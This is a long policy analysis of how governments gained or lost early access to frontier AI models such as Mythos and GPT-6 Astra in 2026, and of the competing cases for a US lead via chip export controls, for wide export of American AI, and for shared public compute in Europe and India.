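Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners, all in the United States. AISI did not get access, although it had tested Mythos Preview in the spring and helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

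OpenAI was more open with foreign testers. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September, and ENISA had access within about a week. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5, but not Mythos 5.1, on or shortly before 10 September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) attributes the delay to months of argument over the kind and extent of access, which the June order complicated. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency is testing, and the results could depend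 on the safeguards in place. EU rules that let the Commission examine the riskiest models became enforceable on 2 August, but the Commission has not said whether they affected ENISA's access.

Britain's position looked worse later that month, when ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the White House had asked the two companies not to give AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. The models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, launched on 22 September, so the institute stood to lose the chance to test them before release.

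The dispute was short. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access, after the government had worked with Washington to secure this. He added that the institute had access to Gemini 4 Argon, Google's most powerful model, which Google had not released to the public. Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models* describes the continued access as a reversal by the Trump administration.

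Reports of access can be unreliable, as India's case shows. In June, The Indian Express' *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that several government agencies were understood to have received Mythos, including CERT-In, the national computer emergency team. In July, the country's IT secretary said that India was still negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities (*India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost*, 2026). In November, The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* reported that CERT-In had "recently" received it. The June report was probably premature, since the IT secretary spoke on the record and the November report fits what he said.

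| Public body | Mythos Preview (7 April) | Mythos 5 (9 June) | Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | From the first round | Tested Fable 5, the same underlying model, before launch; use of Mythos 5 unknown | Testing bodies had it; dates unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| UK's AISI | From the first round | Had it by early September; start unknown | Not at launch; later unknown | Before release | By 12 October |
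| Japan's government | By 3 June | Unknown | Not at launch; later unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| EU's ENISA | Offered 29 May; no sign of use | By 10 September | No, as of 10 September | Within about a week | Unknown |
| India's CERT-In | A version of Mythos by November; which one unknown | See left | Not at launch; later unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Other governments | More than 15 countries in the June expansion; public bodies mostly unknown | Unknown | Not at launch; later unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

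On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and for building into other products. It is unknown which governments tested them beforehand. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), drawing on interviews by Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models that they have not released, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones inside the companies. In that case, even the US organisations that get access first would be waiting for models the developers already have.

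### What early access was worth

By early June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing them. An organisation that gets the model early but has few engineers to write and install repairs may gain little beyond a long list of its own flaws.

Much of the benefit also reaches people who never had the model. If Microsoft uses Mythos to find and repair a flaw in Windows, a ministry in a country without access gets the repair with its next update. Anthropic's choice of partners makes this kind of spillover more likely. Software that only one country uses, such as a tax authority's own system or an old program that runs a power grid, benefits much less. To find and repair flaws in that software with the model, a government has to use it directly or rely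 on a company that has it.

Even then, CERT-In may hesitate, because Mythos runs on servers it does not control and the agency is wary of exposing sensitive data about government systems and critical infrastructure. It has therefore limited itself to small experiments. The EU's argument with Anthropic over access to its systems had a similar cause. A state that depends on a foreign model for its defence has to reveal its weaknesses to a foreign company, which the American agencies with the earliest access do not have to do.

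Attackers can use a flaw without waiting for anyone to install a repair. The Indian Express cites a Financial Times report of 4 June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations, with the company's engineers working inside the agency. If that is right, at least one government was using the model against other countries' systems, or preparing to, before most governments could use it to check their own. The number of usable flaws the agency found is not public.

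India had other models to use while it waited for Mythos. In July officials said that these gave CERT-In around 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. They did not say how they had measured this, so the figure is hard to interpret. A tool that misses a third of flaws is still good if those flaws are minor, but it leaves the defender exposed if they are the ones a skilled attacker would use.

The nineteen-day shutdown in June is a poor test of how much harm a delay does, because American organisations also lost the new models for the first two weeks, and the order did not cover Mythos Preview or any other Anthropic model. Nobody has published figures on whether the countries that waited suffered more attacks or repaired fewer flaws. The waits of five months for ENISA and about seven for CERT-In were long enough to matter more, but they were due partly to Anthropic's security requirements and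 the recipients' own conditions as well as to Washington.

A forecast by Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much preparation time the longer waits took away. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months (between December 2026 and June 2027), possibly without safeguards. On that forecast, Japan, which had access by 3 June, had six to twelve months to prepare. ENISA had about three to nine months. CERT-In, which started in November, may have had only a few weeks, and at most about seven months.

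## The case for keeping a lead

Many American politicians, researchers and AI companies want the United States and its allies to keep their lead in AI over China, and to widen it if they can. Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, is one of the fullest recent statements of this view. Anthropic thinks American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a stronger version of the case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought a lead of a couple of years could give the United States complete military dominance.

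The argument has five premises:

1. Governments can withhold compute from a rival more easily than they can withhold ideas, data or talent.
2. More compute produces better models.
3. Better models help build their successors, so a lead in compute turns into a lasting lead in AI.
4. The state with the best AI shapes the rules for using it and gains a military advantage, and it is better for that state to be a democracy.
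5. A wide lead gives the leader time to be careful.

If these are right, democracies should keep advanced chips away from authoritarian rivals, and from China in particular, while they are still ahead.

### From chips to better models

Chips suit this policy because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and a government can stop a shipment of them much more easily than it can stop people sharing know-how. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, draws this contrast using the example of DeepSeek, which released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's methods, perhaps through casual conversations at Silicon Valley parties.

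China's chip production is still small. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought China had a good chance of making enough chips with older manufacturing technology, and that electricity would limit the largest clusters. China builds power plants much faster than the United States, so he put less faith in export controls and more in stopping the theft of algorithms and model weights. The Huawei projections count against his chip forecast so far. But a thief who copied a leading model's weights would still have the trained model without needing the chips to train it.

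Supporters of a lead accept that training AI to a given level of capability takes less and less compute. Egan cites research finding that the requirement halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a fixed amount of compute could, in two years, train a model that would require eight times as much compute today. But the leader can apply the same improvements to more chips, so by the time a follower reaches the leader's old position, the leader has advanced too. Anthropic accordingly describes a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line.

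Anthropic also argues that more compute helps researchers find these improvements because it lets them run more experiments. As AI models do more of the research, the company with the best model should be able to improve it faster.

Chinese models are only months behind, which is puzzling if compute matters so much. Anthropic credits the talent of Chinese researchers, but also their smuggled and rented chips and their use of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The target of a 12-to-24-month lead depends heavily on this explanation. If Chinese companies are close mainly because of their own engineering, closing the loopholes will help the United States much less.

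Anthropic's best evidence about chips comes from Chinese executives who say that scarce compute is holding them back. Distillation is harder to judge. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, China's Ministry of Commerce denies that Chinese companies distilled American models, but also argues that the practice is widespread in both countries.

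### What the leader would gain

Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's ability to stay politically stable while AI changes its economy. It considers intelligence the most important, but not enough to win on its own. In the scenario it wants to avoid, Chinese models in 2028 are a few months behind American ones, but the Chinese government puts them to use faster, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres sell cheap, adequate AI across poorer countries. In the scenario it favours, China takes until 2029 or 2030 to match a 2028 American model, and democracies use that time to set rules.

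Both Anthropic and Aschenbrenner fear that AI would make authoritarian rule harder to escape. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and those people can refuse. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictatorship with an obedient robotic police force and army might last indefinitely, because it would no longer need human cooperation. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

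Anthropic begins its military case with existing models, arguing that if a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, China's government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had such a model. It thinks a government can deploy a new hacking or targeting capability within weeks.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, at least a tenfold acceleration. At ten times the normal pace, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, and a two-month lead equals less than two years. He compares the 20-year gap to the one in the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead fought an Iraqi army of roughly equal size. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader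 could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines and shooting down its remaining missiles.

Nobody can measure that acceleration yet, and a state can win battles without gaining control of a country. Mateusz, who wrote a critique of the race for the research group Convergence Analysis, notes that the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to get the governments it wanted. This objection weakens Anthropic's case less than Aschenbrenner's, because Anthropic's requires only a lead that deters attacks and wins better terms in negotiations. But the benefits of such a lead are smaller, so they justify only smaller costs and risks.

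### Time to be careful

Supporters also argue that a lead would make AI development safer. If American and Chinese companies are evenly matched, each has a reason to release models before testing them properly, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a two-month lead would have no margin for safety. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a dangerous point, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead.

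He considers a treaty between equals too unstable, since either side could secretly break it and gain a decisive advantage. He would negotiate once it was clear that the United States was going to win. The United States would then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AI, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He admits that a rival might attack the leader's data centres before that point, which makes the period just before the deal the most dangerous part of his plan.

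Anthropic adds that Chinese companies have a weaker safety record. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When the US government's testing centre used a common jailbreak on DeepSeek's R1-0528, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American lead, but they don't show that American companies would use a longer lead to slow down.

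Even if every Chinese developer were two years behind, American companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing each other for the same customers. The safety argument for a lead therefore also depends on regulation or an agreement among the leading companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower development, and The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep the chip controls while cooperating with China on its pace.

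Anthropic expects China to engage more readily when the United States is far ahead. A little evidence supports this. In September, with China well behind in compute, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would set up an AI dialogue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). But the American rule on rented chips came out days before the dialogue's planned first session, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests the dispute could affect the talks. A country that is behind may agree to talk but still refuse to make important concessions.

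### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Republican Senator Jim Banks is trying to turn this view into law. He introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the spring of 2026, with Democrats such as Elizabeth Warren among the cosponsors, and in July he got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from his office, quotes him as saying that the winner of the AI race "will determine the future of global military superiority".

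The July version would prohibit exports of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern for 18 months. For weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that exports would not reduce American supply or help unauthorised users get remote access. Officials already refuse licences for the newest chips by default, so the ban would mainly stop a president from changing that policy.

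Congress has some reason to worry about keeping the US lead in compute. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, though none had shipped. They describe a revised bill that would permanently ban the most advanced chips. Eastland, writing on 4 December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, says the ban would last at least 18 months. By then, congressional leaders had approved adding the bill to the final defence package, along with a bill on tracking chips and the Match Act, which would restrict chipmaking equipment, but none of the three was law.

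### Whether seeking a lead starts the race

Mateusz separates four claims that supporters of the race usually treat as one: that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States would benefit from having it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that trying to get it is the best US option even after other states react. He thinks critics have paid too little attention to the chance that neither side gets a decisive advantage, which could leave both in an expensive and dangerous standoff.

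He also finds little evidence, as of early 2025, that China's leaders were seeking world domination through AI. They seemed more interested in particular uses of it. An American crash programme might change their minds, much as the Manhattan Project led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb.

Export controls differ from a crash programme because they reduce a rival's ability to race, even if they increase its desire to. This is a better reply than the usual one, which is that China would race anyway. Anthropic notes that Beijing launched its big programmes to build a chip industry years before the American controls, but that shows only that China wanted its own chips, a much more ordinary ambition than world domination.

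Chip curbs may also help the rival's chipmakers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports that the day after the November rule, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell more than 6%, while shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9%. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt Chinese AI companies and increase demand for Chinese chips. One day's trading can't show which effect will be larger by 2028.

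### Who gains and who decides

Anthropic sells some of the leading models, so weaker Chinese competition would help its business, and it has lobbied for the policy. *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei met Warren privately in February, shortly before she announced the Senate version of the OVERWATCH bill. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the company's paper ill-timed. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, criticises Anthropic for asserting its beliefs without considering contrary evidence.

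Companies on the other side also have money at stake. According to Eastland, Banks told Nvidia's chief executive at a hearing in December that the company had spent $5 million lobbying against an earlier bill of his. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to check its claims, especially about distillation, where it is both the accuser and one of the alleged victims. The argument about compute relies less on Anthropic's word because other researchers independently estimate chip supplies.

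The word "democracies" raises a different problem, because in practice the United States makes most of the decisions. In June 2026 it cut off its allies' citizens from Anthropic's newest models. The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) says allies will have access to top-tier AI, but that ownership, oversight and strategic leverage will "remain permanently with the United States". The Match Act would go further and restrict what Dutch and Japanese companies can sell to China.

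Supporters can reply that Washington needs its allies. It can't keep chipmaking equipment from China without the Netherlands and Japan, and the revised Match Act has American officials negotiate with key allies before imposing controls. Egan, who supports an American lead, warns that too much restriction alienates allies and encourages them to seek other suppliers. She would keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, and supply other partners with less powerful compute. Her plan would give allies more reason to support the lead, but most of them would still have no say in how the United States used it.

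### China's account

Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. In Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook". President Xi Jinping has argued more broadly that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Chan and Ng, *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI*, 2026).

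Anthropic openly wants to limit China's compute and slow its AI progress. It says its concern is with the Communist Party's power, not with the Chinese people, citing the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. But a Chinese company that designs medicines faces the same presumption of denial for a B200 chip as one that supplies the army, so the controls also affect many people who have nothing to do with repression.

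China can also retaliate against restrictions. The Business Times describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

### Which premises evidence can test

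Whether an elected government ought to lead is a question of values, but most of the other premises lead to testable predictions. For example, if the United States can withhold compute, the November rule should reduce how much Chinese companies rent abroad. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented chips to provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%.

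If more compute produces better models, a growing gap in compute should widen the gap between American and Chinese models. If better models also help developers build the next ones faster, the gap between models should grow even while the ratio of compute stays the same. Past cases can show how often a technological lead gave a state power over others. And if a wide lead makes developers careful, those furthest ahead should be the most willing to delay a release.

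## The case for selling widely and adopting fast

DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model in little more than four months. If a rival can catch up that quickly, a country may do better to focus less on being first and more on getting its technology widely used. This view has two versions. The Trump administration and the chip designer Nvidia want to sell American technology abroad so that other countries come to rely on it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues from history that a country gains most by spreading a technology through its own economy. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other.

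### Selling before others catch up

The commercial argument depends on how hard it is to change suppliers. Developers write much of the world's AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt and retest its code, retrain its engineers and do without some familiar tools. As more people use CUDA, developers have more reason to write tools for it, which attracts more users. A government that builds its tax system on American chips, cloud services and models may therefore keep them long after a Chinese company offers something equally good. The revenue from these sales pays for research on the next generation of products.

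If the United States refuses to sell, Chinese suppliers may get the benefits instead. PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech* quotes the administration's warning that failing to meet foreign demand would be an "unforced error" that sends countries to America's rivals. In *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the America First Policy Institute hopes to make American AI the global default and expects exports to bring manufacturing jobs home.

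The administration and Nvidia have different views on selling chips to China. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommends exports to allies and partners, but the same chapter calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, wanted to sell to China as well, saying that half the world's AI researchers were there. American chips will probably remain the standard if those researchers write software for them, but writing it for Huawei's chips would give Huawei the tools it needs to compete everywhere else.

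### What the export programme offers

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an AI export programme. The order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), aims to reduce dependence on adversaries' AI and to "secure our continued technological dominance". The department now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "super intelligence".

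The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions for consortia of companies that offer a package with five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for particular uses such as health care. The lead company must be American. The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware qualifies if American content makes up at least 51% of its value. Americans must also own at least 51% of the company behind the model, although a consortium can use a foreign open-weight model if an American company installs and supports it. The program excludes models from China and other "countries of concern."

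In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model for a package sold in its own country. For example, a package for France could in principle use a model from the French company Mistral.

American officials present the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies. The consortia get priority for export licences and for referrals to government finance agencies. The order mentions loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance, but the consortia are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a sale.

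Progress has been slow. The order gave the department 90 days to establish the programme, but applications opened only in April 2026, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and confusion. Companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). The department named the first 33 consortia on 16 November. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies, because some lead several consortia, and notes that selection is not an export contract. The large chip sales to the Gulf came from separate negotiations.

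Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). If its next sale is to one of those governments, the programme may have added little. A better test of the programme would be whether it wins customers that were about to choose Huawei. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers, which suits buyers who want American chips but not American applications.

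### How the programme fits with the November restrictions

The Commerce Department released its rule on rented computing on 16 November, the same day it named the consortia. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

The two policies are compatible if the aim is to sell to everyone except China and a few other adversaries. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries exempts American-owned buyers, so it favours exporting computing from American-run data centres over selling chips to local companies. The requirement also makes the export programme more valuable in those countries, because the programme offers priority in licensing, which is useful only where buyers need a licence.

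But the rule may also discourage customers. CNAS (2025) notes that the Biden administration's quota system provoked a backlash from allies and partners, and describes Trump's promotion of exports as a markedly different approach. Now the same department is telling Singapore and Brazil both that they should build on American technology and that they are a smuggling risk. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies are expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America, so some of these customers have another seller.

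### What sales to China would buy

One objection to Huang's version of the argument is that the chips would make China stronger. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. If they averaged the H200's rating, delivering them would have added almost a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated China had in April. Chinese companies could train and run models on those chips whichever country's software they used.

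Nvidia's supporters reply that China would then depend on American technology. That dependence would be weak, because the United States can't switch off an ordinary chip after delivery. China would need Nvidia for software updates and the next generation of chips, but it could use the chips it had while building its own industry. The argument is stronger for sales to allies, since a chip in Japan helps China only if someone smuggles it out or rents it to a Chinese company.

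Nvidia also has a large financial interest in selling to China. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reports that customers headquartered in China provided $7.9 billion of its revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8% of the total. This interest is a reason to check Huang's claims, but not to dismiss them. The claim that sales to China fund research does look weak. When Nvidia can sell every chip that TSMC makes for it, those sales bring in little extra money, because other customers would have bought the chips.

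### Whether controls sped up China's chip industry

In May 2025 Huang called the controls "a failure". Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reports his argument that the controls gave Chinese chip companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. He said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, and by October he put it at zero.

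Export controls could plausibly strengthen Chinese chipmakers. Without controls, most Chinese AI companies would buy the best chip available, and a weaker local one would struggle to find customers. A ban on the best chip gives the local supplier revenue, as well as customers who find its chip's faults and write the missing software. Salkunrakentaja's *Nvidian Kiinan markkinaosuus romahti 95 prosentista nollaan* (2025) reports that the Chinese chip designer Cambricon's revenue had multiplied and that Huawei had published plans for new AI chips up to 2028. Huawei was also linking thousands of chips into large systems to make up for each chip's weakness.

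On the other reading, China would have done most of this anyway. Its government was funding a domestic chip industry years before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, and Chinese authorities helped push Nvidia out. Salkunrakentaja describes customs inspections that in practice blocked Nvidia's remaining deliveries, and official advice to ByteDance and Alibaba to stop ordering Nvidia's China-specific chips. Chinese chips were also still well behind Nvidia's. Cambricon's had reached about 80% of the performance of the A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020.

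Nvidia's loss of market share in China doesn't show that Chinese chipmakers have advanced, because a company barred from selling its product loses share even if its competitors make no progress. H20 sales are better evidence. They did not recover after Washington allowed them again in 2025, which suggests that lifting controls no longer restores China's dependence on American chips. Huang's supporters can argue that the controls destroyed China's trust in American suppliers, while his critics can argue that Beijing had always intended to replace them.

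Chip export controls probably increased the effort and money China puts into chips. It is less clear whether they increased its output, because the United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make chips. Chip controls send customers to Huawei, while equipment controls limit how much Huawei can deliver. Arguments about "export controls" often fail to distinguish these two effects.

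### The buyer's side

Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) objects that the plan would tie partners into "dependent tech ecosystems". A country that relies on an American model hosted in the United States can lose access overnight, as everyone using Anthropic's newest models found in June 2026. Owning chips is safer, but the most convenient packages combine chips with hosted services.

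Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* argues that marketing the technology as American may make it harder to sell, since many governments want AI they control. It also gives the best reply to this objection, which is that the main alternative may come from companies under the Chinese Communist Party's "comprehensive leadership". A small country may therefore have to choose which large country to depend on.

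The strategic case for selling widely rests partly on the leverage Washington gains when other countries rely on American technology. But each time Washington uses that leverage, it gives customers a reason to find another supplier, even a more expensive one. A government that mainly wants its technology to remain the standard would do better to promise, in enforceable contracts, not to cut customers off.

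### Ding's argument from history

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that the most important technologies are general-purpose ones, such as electricity and computers. These keep improving, have uses in most industries, and need many further inventions before those industries can use them well. He thinks they don't fit the older view that countries rise by dominating new industries early and collecting monopoly profits until others catch up.

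Economies take decades to adjust to a technology like electricity. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half by 1920. Owners first had to redesign factories built around a central steam engine. By the time such a technology transforms an economy, other countries have usually learned how it works. The country that adapts it to the most industries then gains the most.

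Ding argues that adopting a technology across an economy depends more on many competent engineers than on a few brilliant inventors. It also requires colleges to train those engineers, links between the colleges and industry, and common technical standards that let a method developed in one factory work in another. As the technology spreads, productivity rises across the economy, and a larger economy can support more military power.

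One of his cases is the United States, which became the world's leading economy between about 1870 and 1914 even though Germany was stronger in many of the new scientific industries. German companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes, and only one American won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry before 1931.

Ding's explanation is the spread of machine tools that cut metal parts so precisely that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. American gun makers developed much of this method, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and later cars adopted it. Britain had pioneered many machine tools, and in the 1850s it sent engineers to study American factories and bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield. But Ding argues that the method spread much more widely in American industry, helped by new technical colleges and common standards in mechanical engineering.

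The timing is a problem for this explanation. The economic historian Stephen Broadberry found in 1998 that American manufacturing workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and that this ratio changed little afterwards. The United States overtook Britain in overall productivity mainly through gains in services and the movement of workers out of farming. Widespread mechanisation could still explain why the manufacturing gap was already so large, but so could abundant raw materials and a huge home market.

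### What would make AI an exception

Project Glasswing is a small example in Ding's favour, since its partners soon had too few people to check and repair all the serious software flaws on their lists.

Factories needed engineers to redesign them for electricity, but AI might eventually be able to redesign a company's software and procedures itself. Adoption could then take years instead of decades, and a country with few engineers would be at less of a disadvantage. If AI also speeds up AI research, the leader might pull further ahead before others have adopted its earlier inventions. Some uses also don't depend on the wider economy. For example, a military hacking unit can use a model like Mythos while the country's hospitals and factories still run on old software.

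The inventor can also control access to AI more easily than access to most earlier technologies. Foreigners could copy a machine tool once they had one to study, but users of a hosted model never get its parameters. Open-weight models are harder to control because users can download the parameters.

Even if AI follows the historical pattern, Ding's theory doesn't support selling chips to everyone. A country needs a great deal of computing to run AI throughout its economy, so a rival with few chips may be unable to deploy even its existing models widely. Someone who accepts the theory could support keeping the chip controls and spending public money to train engineers at home. Huang's argument for selling to China requires the further claim that Chinese reliance on American chips is worth more to the United States than faster adoption of AI is to China.

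## The case for shared access

Selling American technology widely gives other countries more AI, but the American government and a few companies still decide who can buy it and who can keep using it. Many researchers and governments outside the leading group want access they can count on. They disagree on whether it should come through computing centres of their own, a jointly owned laboratory, a guaranteed right to use the leaders' models, or published models that anyone can run.

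### Fairness, security and oversight

The argument from fairness is that AI may replace workers in every country, but most of the companies that earn money from it are in the United States and China, whose governments decide how to tax them. Irwin and colleagues expect this to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. They also warn that countries will differ in the number and quality of AI agents they can use. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that training courses and national AI strategies can't make up for missing hardware.

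A rich country may have plenty of access and still fear losing it. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to air power. A country that buys foreign aircraft relies on the seller, and one that flies from another country's airfields may find them closed. The American order that shut down Anthropic's newest models in June showed that access to AI can also be withdrawn. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, and *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canadians took the order as a sign that middle powers need to guarantee their access.

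Clancy and Naugle suggest measuring a country's AI sovereignty by the share of the compute it uses that it also controls. A country that uses 100,000 H100-equivalents and controls 25,000 of them would score 25%. But a country that uses only 1,000 chips and controls them all would score 100%, so a country can score high with very little capability.

The third argument for shared access is oversight. If a country's banks and hospitals rely on a foreign model, its government has good reason to test the model rather than take the developer's word for what it does. Britain's AI Security Institute and the EU's ENISA wanted early access partly for this purpose.

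The arguments from fairness, security and oversight call for different kinds of access. Fairness requires a lot of cheap computing, or money instead. Security requires computing that no foreign government can switch off, though it need not be the best available. Oversight requires very little computing, but the developer has to cooperate. Even a state with a huge data centre could not examine a closed American model without permission.

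### Public compute in Europe and India

The largest public programme outside the United States and China is the EU's plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories". EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and other European states buy supercomputers, is running the competition. Its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets the minimum sizes. Four medium sites would each open with 25,000 H100-equivalents and expand to 75,000, and three large sites would each open with 40,000 and expand to 100,000. Together, the seven sites would have 220,000 at opening and 600,000 at full size.

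Private companies would pay most of the cost. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. Most of the public money is uncertain. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match, and the rest of its share depends on the next long-term EU budget.

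Over five years, public authorities would buy computing time at the sites for researchers, small companies and government bodies, but would not own the sites. The operators would sell the rest of the time commercially. If public money, a third of the total, bought a third of the time, these users would share about 200,000 H100-equivalents once the sites reached full size. When a public body needs most of a site at once, for example to train a large model, the operator has to make room only on a "best-efforts basis".

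The tender is meant to keep control in Europe. A company under European control must lead each project, and a public governance body must approve any sale of computing to foreign customers that raises security concerns. This screening also covers capacity the site rents to large American cloud companies, but those companies may run their own services there without meeting the rules on keeping data under European control.

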